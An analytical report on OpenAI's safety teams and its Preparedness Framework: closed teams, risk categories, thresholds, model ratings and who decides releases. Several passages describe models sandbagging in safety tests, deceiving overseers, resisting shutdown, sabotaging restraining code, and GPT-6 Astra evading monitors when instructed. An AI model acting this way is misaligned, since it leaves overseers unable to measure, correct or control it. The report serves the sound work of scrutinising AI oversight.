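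New kinds of risk are harder to assign than combinations of old ones because nobody is responsible for them yet. One example is the readability of a model's reasoning. Developers rely on reading what a model writes as it works through a problem to notice when it is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak had been trying to find out why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to read, and according to the letter, this is happening with frontier models in general. If so, tests in any field become less trustworthy, because testers have more trouble telling whether a model failed a dangerous task or held back. Readability is not one of the areas in OpenAI's statement, and two of the people known to have worked on it, Korbak and Balesni, no longer work at the company.

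A head of Preparedness could have argued for making this a category of its own. A leader for biology could also argue for it, but that would be outside their job. Of the people publicly named, Jain and Glaese are best placed to take it up.

Forecasting was part of the Preparedness team's work from the beginning. Each research leader can presumably forecast within a field, and Scandinaro's new work on self-improvement sounds like it is at least half forecasting. But the fields affect one another. If AI agents double the speed of OpenAI's research, the next model may reach a dangerous level in cybersecurity or biology sooner than the specialists in those fields expect, and they would need safeguards this year that they had planned for next year. The self-improvement forecast should therefore be an input to the others. It is not known whether OpenAI has a routine for passing it on. Joshua Achiam,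 whose title was chief futurist, also announced in July that he was leaving, though it's uncertain how much of this forecasting he did.

Separate leaders could also require different amounts of evidence before rating a model High. For example, the biology leader might do so whenever testers cannot rule out that the model would help a beginner, while the cybersecurity leader might wait until a model has carried out a complete attack. Both rules are defensible, but "below High" would then mean "probably safe" in one report and "not yet proven dangerous" in the other, and an executive who read both might not notice. A single head of Preparedness could insist on one rule. With separate leaders, someone above them has to check for such differences or write a rule detailed enough to prevent them.

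OpenAI has had at least one programme that might help, on safety cases. Jasmine Wang, the third signatory of the letter, co-led it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power have used the method for decades. It requires people to state their assumptions, so a reviewer could compare a biology case with a cybersecurity case and see where the standards differ. Since Wang shared the leadership, somebody may still be running the programme, but its place in the new structure is unclear.

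Outside assessors may do some of this checking. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work on site and independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Safeguards and monitoring matter in every risk area, so the assessors could notice inconsistencies that the separate leaders miss. But the announced subjects do not include the capability tests. If the two scores for the imagined model were both slightly too low to trigger safeguards, the assessors might have no reason to look at them together.

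## What became of the work when OpenAI closed earlier safety teams

Before the July 2026 change, OpenAI had already closed three teams working on safety or its mission: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October, and Mission Alignment in early 2026. Each time, team members could move to other jobs in the company, and at least some of the work was supposed to go with them. It is easier to find out where the people went than whether the work continued, but there is some evidence on both.

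### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Developers at the time relied on people to judge a model's answers during training, and people can't reliably judge work that is beyond them. OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, check that it could be trusted, and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the research. To test its methods for checking models, the team would deliberately train some to misbehave and see whether the methods caught them.

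OpenAI promised this effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the next four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had 1,000 chips in July 2023 (an invented number), the team would get 200 of them from the start under the first reading, but only 10 or 20 until the summer of 2026 under the last.

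OpenAI also left unclear who would receive the computing power. In the body of its announcement, it pledged the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new Superalignment team its main bet and said it expected many other teams to contribute. So OpenAI never strictly promised that team the whole fifth, although most people thought it had.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20%. It received computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In April 2026 The New Yorker put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and this report relies on Tech Brew's summary for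 the later figure, but the two accounts are consistent.

The last reading required only 1% or 2% in the first year, but this is a less persuasive defense of OpenAI because it closed the team in its eleventh month. The four years do not end until July 2027, though, and the pledge has become much easier to keep, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 must be a small part of what it has now. OpenAI may already have kept the promise, if it counts alignment research in every team. Outsiders can't check this without figures from the company and a definition of what counts as alignment research.

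### Why Sutskever and Leike left

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a director, voted for the firing and then publicly regretted it, and Altman soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after this, and sources also said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over them. Another source thought the trouble had been there from the start. The five accounts imply that resources for a project OpenAI had called critical depended heavily on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues. But if the trouble was there from the start, either the company's leaders had never given the project the priority they announced or they simply had too few chips for everyone.

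Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. According to OODA Loop, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they "reached a breaking point". He said that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Goldman (2024), he ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture.

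OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said their own approach to safety relied on rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that they preferred testing models under development to working out in theory how to make much more powerful ones safe.

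That was in effect an argument for the kind of work done by the Preparedness team, then about seven months old. Brockman made a very similar case for the 2026 restructuring and its "deeper integration" of safety and model development. But OpenAI used the argument in 2024 to justify breaking up a group that worked on future AI, and by 2026 was also using it to reorganise the people who tested current models.

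Salib (2024), a law professor, drew the harshest conclusion from the closure in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. Salib argued that Sutskever and Leike weren't just clinging to an obsolete department, because they could easily have taken well-paid jobs making AI more capable, at OpenAI or elsewhere. In Salib's view, people who believe AI is extremely dangerous would leave the best-equipped laboratory only if it had clearly stopped supporting safety work. This is a good argument about Leike, who gave much the same explanation himself. Sutskever's reasons are less clear because he took part in the attempt to remove Altman. Salib also did not consider that OpenAI's leaders might have agreed about the danger but disagreed about how to address it, which is roughly what Altman and Brockman claimed.

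OpenAI said publicly that it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took seriously the possibility that this would help, but still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

### What can be traced of Superalignment's research

In December 2023, before it closed, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, as a stand-in for people controlling AI smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said that the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of computing power.

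Many of the people who could have continued the work soon left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed eight more departures by August, including co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo described those who left as "individually giving up", but he also said that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Since he was one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, he had no obvious reason to say something that helped the company unless he believed it.

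Later evidence also shows that OpenAI did not stop doing alignment research in May 2024. Kolter included an alignment team when he listed OpenAI's safety groups in court in May 2026. Korbak's research on whether people can follow a model's written reasoning also belongs to the general problem Superalignment was meant to solve, which is how people can supervise AI whose work they can't easily check.

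There is much less evidence that the original project continued. None of these later accounts mentions a four-year deadline or a reserved share of computing power. Tech Brew also reports that when The New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing human extinction or something close to it, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may only have been unfamiliar with the term. But Altman told the same magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a far weaker commitment than the one from 2023.

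The public record from 2024 is thin partly because people were afraid to talk. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their equity if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was fixing its paperwork. Still, a former researcher's silence that spring is not evidence that their project was being well managed.

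### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage announced the end of the AGI Readiness team in October 2024 in his resignation post, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. As senior adviser for AGI readiness, he had advised OpenAI's executives and board. He divided readiness into two questions, whether OpenAI could handle increasingly powerful AI responsibly and whether the rest of the world could manage it, including by regulating companies like OpenAI.

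Brundage answered no to both questions, and added that no other leading developer was ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question, which he thought depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems proved to be. His judgement was therefore less damning than it sounds on its own, because being unready then did not rule out being ready in time. But if OpenAI's leaders did agree that they were unready, it is odd that they broke up the team that was studying the problem. They may have seen the team as support for Brundage's advisory job and not worth keeping without him.

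Brundage's reasons for leaving were milder than Leike's. He wanted time for research he couldn't fit into the job. He also found OpenAI's limits on publishing too tight, although he accepted that a company needs some. He thought the public was right to be suspicious of policy ideas from people with a financial interest in AI. He had already told the executives and board a good deal about what OpenAI needed to fix. He still encouraged people to work there, particularly on safety.

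The economists on Brundage's team moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Brundage was helping to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was then building. The rest of the staff were to be spread among other teams, but Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not say how.

The experience of Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, suggests that this was less orderly than it sounds. She testified in the Musk trial that OpenAI gave team members the chance to find other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she dated the end of Superalignment to late 2024, about half a year after it actually ended. Neither point casts much doubt on her account of her own job search.

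She also testified that the team was especially worried about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of the world's AI capability. It's hard to think of another team at OpenAI that would naturally study this. Economic research could obviously move to the chief economist the company had just hired. But studying whether companies like OpenAI have too much power doesn't help release a model, so a manager preparing a launch would have little reason to assign staff to it.

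Some of the work Brundage's teams started has survived. They began OpenAI's external red teaming and led the work on its first several system cards, and OpenAI still uses outside testers and publishes system cards. But Brundage described these as achievements of the teams he had led over six years, and other staff could have taken them over long before the closure. The advice to executives and the board would be a better test of the closure's effect, but it was private, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it continued or whether its quality fell.

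### Mission Alignment

The Mission Alignment team's name is a little misleading, because its job was to keep OpenAI itself, rather than the company's models, true to the mission. According to Platformer, Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the team, the same day that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, announced her departure. Data Phoenix describes the job as explaining the mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public, and ensuring that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with that mission. The second duty is a form of oversight, which is a lot to ask of six or seven people.

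When OpenAI confirmed the closure in February 2026, a spokesperson said that the members would do similar work in their new roles and described the change as routine for a fast-growing company, Dataconomy reported. Achiam became chief futurist and planned to study how the world would respond to AGI with Jason Pruet, an OpenAI physicist. By mid-August, Axios was listing Achiam among those who had left OpenAI.

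The promise of similar work is more believable for some of the team's duties than for others. Employees can explain OpenAI's mission to the public from almost any department. But someone who had checked whether product decisions fitted the mission, and who then moved to a product team, would be checking their own manager's decisions. OpenAI has not publicly said which teams the members joined, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

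The closure also makes it harder to follow the AGI Readiness projects that Brundage had been passing to Achiam. The team meant to take them over lasted less than a year and a half. Its staff moved to other teams, and Achiam left OpenAI a few months later. At each stage, OpenAI or Brundage could truthfully say that the work was moving elsewhere. One of Achiam's former colleagues may still be doing some of it, but no named person is publicly responsible for it any more.

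### How the July 2026 change compares

TNW counted the reported disbanding of the Preparedness team as the third time OpenAI had broken up a safety team, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Its list omits Mission Alignment, which is the better comparison. Sutskever, Leike and Brundage all left the company as their teams closed. When Mission Alignment closed, Achiam stayed at first and took a job thinking about the future of AI, and Scandinaro has done something similar.

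OpenAI confirmed that it had closed Mission Alignment but denies having closed Preparedness. Its reassurance was much the same in both cases. In February it said that the members would continue similar work, and in August it pointed to senior people working on each area of risk. Of AGI Readiness's work, the economists' is the easiest to follow because Brundage named both the group that was moving and its new boss. This suggests asking for names when a company gives such reassurance. For preparedness, OpenAI has named only Jain, which is still more than it did for most of Brundage's staff.

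The testing at the centre of preparedness work is better protected than anything the three earlier teams did. The Preparedness Framework requires it, and OpenAI usually releases results with a major new model, so outsiders would probably notice at the next launch if the tests stopped. Forecasting is less protected because, like Brundage's advice, it is mainly for people inside the company. It could shrink for a year before anyone outside knew.

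Superalignment's history also makes OpenAI's denial less reassuring. That team was short of computing power even when it had a name, two prominent leaders and a public pledge. The Preparedness team could likewise exist, as OpenAI says, and still have too few chips or too little time to test a model properly. Time is the more obvious worry, given the shorter release cycles in Chen's July memo.

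## How the Preparedness Framework classifies dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how much testing a model needs and what OpenAI must do in response to the results. The version dated 15 April 2025 was in force at the time of the July 2026 change. Under it, OpenAI rates each model separately in each area of risk, so a model can be at the top level for hacking and below every threshold for speeding up AI research.

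### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI starts with a risk and checks it against five criteria. The risk has to be:

- plausible, meaning that somebody can describe a chain of causes running from frontier AI to severe harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, by the framework's own definition of severe harm;
- net new, meaning that the same kind of attacker couldn't do it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021;
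- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way of stopping it.

OpenAI judges that three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It calls these the Tracked Categories. OpenAI tests for these capabilities before every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold.

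A severe risk is not always tracked. OpenAI took nuclear weapons off the tracked list in 2025, even though they are about as severe as a risk can be. It explained that much of the necessary information is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It did not say which criterion nuclear risk fails, but the most likely one is "measurable".

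Nuclear and radiological risk is now one of five Research Categories, which are areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria yet. Of the other four, Long-range Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, one of the Preparedness team's founding subjects, also covers resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. Undermining Safeguards includes deceiving human overseers and sabotaging the code that restricts the model. Sandbagging means doing worse in a safety test than in real use.

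Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds, but they affect the rules for other risks. If a model is High in any Tracked Category, for example, OpenAI has to report on its safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself pursues harmful ends. If testers suspect that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, they must either find a way around it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sandbag without its monitors detecting it, at least when researchers had instructed it to evade them.

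OpenAI periodically reviews the research and gives the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend changing the framework to move a risk from one list to the other. There is no deadline or numerical trigger. The planned response to self-replication is to make it a Tracked Category, but in 2025 OpenAI thought the threat model, the account of how the harm would happen, was too immature. The attack on Hugging Face has since given OpenAI a real case of models acting without a human attacker's direction, which seems like the kind of evidence such a review needs.

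### High and Critical

A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The thresholds for each category are more specific:

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives somebody with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
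| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
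| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months |

A "hardened" target is well protected, and a zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the developers don't yet know about.

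The biological thresholds show the difference between the levels most clearly. A model reaches High if it lets more people do something that experts could already do. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert do something that nobody could do before, or if it can do the whole job without human help.

The requirements at High also vary by category. All three categories require security controls, largely to stop anyone from stealing the model. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before using the model widely inside the company, because a model that is good at hacking might break out of the systems that contain and monitor it. The guideline for High self-improvement lists only the security controls. OpenAI seems to regard this level mainly as a warning, since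 it wrote that its investments in safety research and security should be well advanced by then.

### The self-improvement threshold in numbers

Only the Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a measurable speed. A model meets the speed condition if it causes a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and if this continues for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its model o1 to its model o3. Its example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

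Cutting the time per generation from 20 weeks to four raises the number of generations a company gets through in a year from 2.6 to 13. OpenAI worried that at such speeds new abilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI, would appear faster than its oversight could find and deal with them.

The framework doesn't specify how long "several months" is. If it means three months, OpenAI will have completed three model generations and begun a fourth by the time it can confirm that the faster pace has lasted. For this reason, OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator. The leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, should give earlier warning, but the framework has no test for what counts as superhuman.

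The speed-up would also be hard to attribute to the model. If OpenAI doubled its stock of chips and hired 500 researchers in the same year, some of the gain would come from the extra chips and researchers. And people could easily disagree about whether a new release was as large an advance as o3 was.

The High threshold has a similar problem. In September 2026, OpenAI estimated that there were three agent days for every researcher day. That seems like more than one assistant per researcher, but OpenAI had not yet released a model rated High in this category. An agent's day may have been worth much less than an engineer's, or the best agents may have run on unreleased models.

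### What counts as evidence

OpenAI uses two kinds of capability test. Scalable evaluations are automated, and OpenAI runs them on every covered model before release. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. Deep dives are slower and include red teaming by experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. They help OpenAI check that the automated tests measure the right thing.

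In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI justified the automated tests by saying it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Heidecke responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

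The testers try to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. They use its strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

The biology results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show how untidy this evidence can be. The indicative thresholds for High came from the performance of human experts:

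- On one test, OpenAI set the threshold at 54%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group of 19 with PhDs. Astra scored 41%, or 45% after an adjustment for refusals.
- On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, the threshold was 80%. Astra scored 63%, but 90% if every refusal counted as a correct answer.
- On a test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, the threshold was 36.4%, and Astra scored 48% even without an adjustment.

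So Astra was below the first threshold, above the third, and above or below the second depending on how one treats refusals. The framework calls for a holistic judgement based on all the evidence, including the quality of each test, rather than a formula that combines the results. This is sensible because a bad test shouldn't decide the rating, but it means outsiders can't recalculate the rating from the published scores.

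Tests for the Critical level in biology are harder to design because, by definition, they concern things nobody has done. In one, Astra had to predict how well three little-studied bat coronaviruses would enter cells with proteins from various mammals. The test used unpublished results from academic experiments. Astra's best score was 0.45, below the indicative threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called it preliminary.

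OpenAI also retired an older protein test, partly because some interim versions of the model had found a clue to the answers. The testers had not told the model that only one of five candidates was correct, but a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". Such a clue would make a model look more capable than it is, whereas sandbagging would make it look less capable.

Some newer tests are closer to the wording of the threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried to run as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it could alone, using harmless organisms. The test is directly relevant to the second route to Critical, a full engineering cycle without human intervention, but success in a simulation doesn't establish that the model could run a real laboratory.

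### The two reports and "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI compiles the automated results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive.

If a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI has to write a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the harm could happen, matches safeguards to each of them, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. To address malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model won't help them, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address the separate risk of a misaligned model, it can argue, for instance, that the model reliably follows instructions or that its permissions are too limited for it to do the damage. OpenAI needs at least one such argument for each plausible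 known route to severe harm.

The safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for this. Whether a filter that stops 99 out of 100 attempts is enough depends on how many times an attacker can try before OpenAI closes the account, and on how much one success would help the attacker. The Safety Advisory Group has to judge each case and make a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

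OpenAI previously tested the model again with its safeguards on and checked whether the score had fallen. The company now calls that method flawed, probably because a model that refuses every test question gets a low score even if an attacker can get around the refusals with a clever prompt, and because a capability test can't measure the effect of banning accounts.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates why each safeguard needs its own test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access to the model on 26 October. An early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening when the separate filtering system was switched off. The variants with all the production safeguards always refused them, so a test of the complete system would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated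 variant that refused every such request even without the filters. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release.

OpenAI promises outside testing of this kind only when it thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Under the framework, it also commits to releasing information about the results and safeguards, which it may summarise or redact. In practice, this information appears in the system cards. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the two reports, although The Decoder wrote that OpenAI planned to.

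### What OpenAI must do at Critical

OpenAI must have the safeguards ready before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI should treat models with extreme caution if they have reached Critical or if it forecasts that they will.

The table of thresholds contains a stricter instruction that is nearly identical for all three categories. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

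The instruction to halt applies only until OpenAI has "specified" an adequate Critical standard. If OpenAI finds that a half-trained model is Critical in biology and it has no Critical standard for biology, it has to stop development. Once it writes an adequate standard, that instruction no longer applies, even if engineers need another two months to build the safeguards. The general rule still applies, so OpenAI can't properly resume until the safeguards it actually has are sufficient for development. Together the two rules are fairly demanding, but OpenAI writes the standard and also judges whether it has met it.

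It is also unclear whether the instruction to stop covers only the model in question or extends to a successor built with the same methods. OpenAI does not say whether work to make the model safer may continue, though the 2023 version explicitly allowed it.

The April 2025 framework set no standard for Critical capability. Its detailed security controls and examples of safeguards are for High capability. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. By then, Astra was already near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

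### What changed from the 2023 version

The first framework had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI was to score each model before and after adding safeguards, which it called mitigations. It could release a model only if the second score was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore still release a model that scored critical before mitigation if the mitigations lowered its score to medium or below.

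In 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. It also stopped giving models a second score that took safeguards into account. The rating now describes only what a model can do, and the Safeguards Report covers what OpenAI has done about it. This is clearer in one respect, because adding a filter no longer removes a High rating. But the new requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk lacks the explicit pass mark of the old rule.

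The 2025 framework lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and raised it for biology. In 2023, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find serious flaws "across all software projects" or invent and carry out new attacks. The 2025 wording replaces all software with many hardened critical systems, which is a much easier condition to meet, so OpenAI's strictest duties begin sooner. In biology, a model that enabled anyone to create a known biological threat would have been Critical in 2023, but the 2025 threshold omits that condition.

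OpenAI loosened the framework most in the category it had called model autonomy. Under the 2023 version, a model was rated critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, or steal its own weights despite the security then in place. OpenAI kept the self-improvement part of this category and moved self-replication to the research list, where it has no threshold.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In the 2023 version, a model counted as critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society and that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. This argument is reasonable for a misleading advert but much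 weaker for a model at the old critical level, which OpenAI had described as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. Most entrants in OpenAI's 2023 contest had also stressed persuasion.

OpenAI also loosened the timing of tests. In 2023 it promised to run them during training, including whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. The 2025 version still provides for tests during development, but only if OpenAI's forecasts justify them, and at a checkpoint the company chooses. The duties at the Critical level apply to unfinished models, so a late checkpoint could delay them. The 2023 version assigned the testing to the Preparedness team, which does not appear in the 2025 version.

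### The clause on rivals

One addition in 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements because of another company's behaviour. It applies if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then change the level of safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
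- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. If a rival let anyone download a model that helps beginners make a known pathogen, an attacker whom OpenAI turned away could use that model instead. Keeping every restriction would still obstruct honest biologists and might do little to prevent an attack.

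The main objection is that the clause could lead careful companies to lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful one. Suppose safeguards run from 1 to 10, with OpenAI and a second careful company at 8 and a reckless company at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the reckless company. If the second company has the same rule, it could then cite OpenAI and drop to 5. OpenAI included the condition about staying more protective to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition only slows the decline. The requirement that overall risk must not rise is a better defence, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself and has a commercial interest in the result.

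The clause also does not commit OpenAI to restoring its old safeguards if a rival fixes its dangerous model or switches it off. A rival can do either if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Rivals can also affect decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and OpenAI doesn't have to acknowledge this publicly. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence what counts as sufficient before OpenAI formally changes a requirement.

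### Ratings as of December 2026

OpenAI released its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the card's ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the same ones. The previous generation's ratings are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

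| Tracked Category | GPT-5.6 family, July 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | High | Critical | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High | High |

OpenAI's most capable released model went up a level in two of the three categories in just over four months. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since become the first released model to reach High in self-improvement.

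The biological rating is the most debatable. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models should be rated Critical for biology but is not confident in ruling it out, partly because of possible sandbagging. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. That supports keeping the rating at High, provided High was right for the earlier models.

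## Who decides whether a model may be developed or released

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets out who makes decisions such as rating GPT-6.2 Astra High rather than Critical in biology and approving its release. Staff produce the evidence, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses it and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

The framework does not name a role for the Preparedness team in this process, although the 2023 version did. Disbanding the team would therefore probably not have broken any of OpenAI's written promises.

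### The evidence and the advisers

In the 2025 text, OpenAI writes that "our team" develops the tests and that "we" compile the results, without naming a department. Staff then submit the Capabilities Report to the SAG. Any employee who thinks the company is violating the framework can raise a concern, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate it.

The SAG's members are leaders from across OpenAI. They approve the threat models behind each threshold, and they can ask for slower tests or an outside expert's opinion. The SAG also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Models outside the framework don't need a Capabilities Report.

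When a model has crossed a threshold, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or, if it finds the safeguards inadequate, propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. The instruction is reasonable, but it makes a long delay harder to argue for.

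OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. In 2023 OpenAI promised to consult the board about these appointments, but the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework omits that promise. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a divided SAG can still produce a single recommendation. The framework has no procedure for reporting a minority view.

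It isn't publicly known who leads the SAG now. Sandhini Agarwal had been in charge for two months when Obsolete asked in April 2025, so a one-year term would have ended around February 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have named a later chair. The framework doesn't list the other members, so outsiders can't tell whether the managers whose teams produce the evidence also belong to the group that judges it.

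OpenAI described Agarwal as the person who decided which safeguards were necessary. That doesn't quite match the framework, in which the SAG only recommends them. Both descriptions could be accurate if leadership nearly always accepts the SAG's recommendations, but the SAG's influence would then depend on leadership continuing to accept them.

### The chief executive's last word

The framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all the final decisions, including whether to release a model and how much remaining risk to accept. The framework doesn't limit whom the chief executive can choose, so Altman could designate the executive in charge of selling the model.

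Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendation or decide without one. According to the framework, the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't block a decision by withholding or delaying its advice.

Some rule like this makes sense, because the chief executive shouldn't have to wait for a committee before switching off a released model that turns out to be helping somebody make a pathogen. But the chief executive could also use the rule to release a model before the SAG had finished its review. The model would still need safeguards that the chief executive judged adequate. OpenAI could have avoided this by letting leadership act alone only to stop or restrict a model.

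Suppose the SAG finds the safeguards on a High model inadequate and asks for three more weeks, but the chief executive releases the model anyway. OpenAI has to document the reports the SAG received and the group's decision and reasoning. It does not promise to record why leadership rejected the advice. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information, so they could probably find out about the disagreement.

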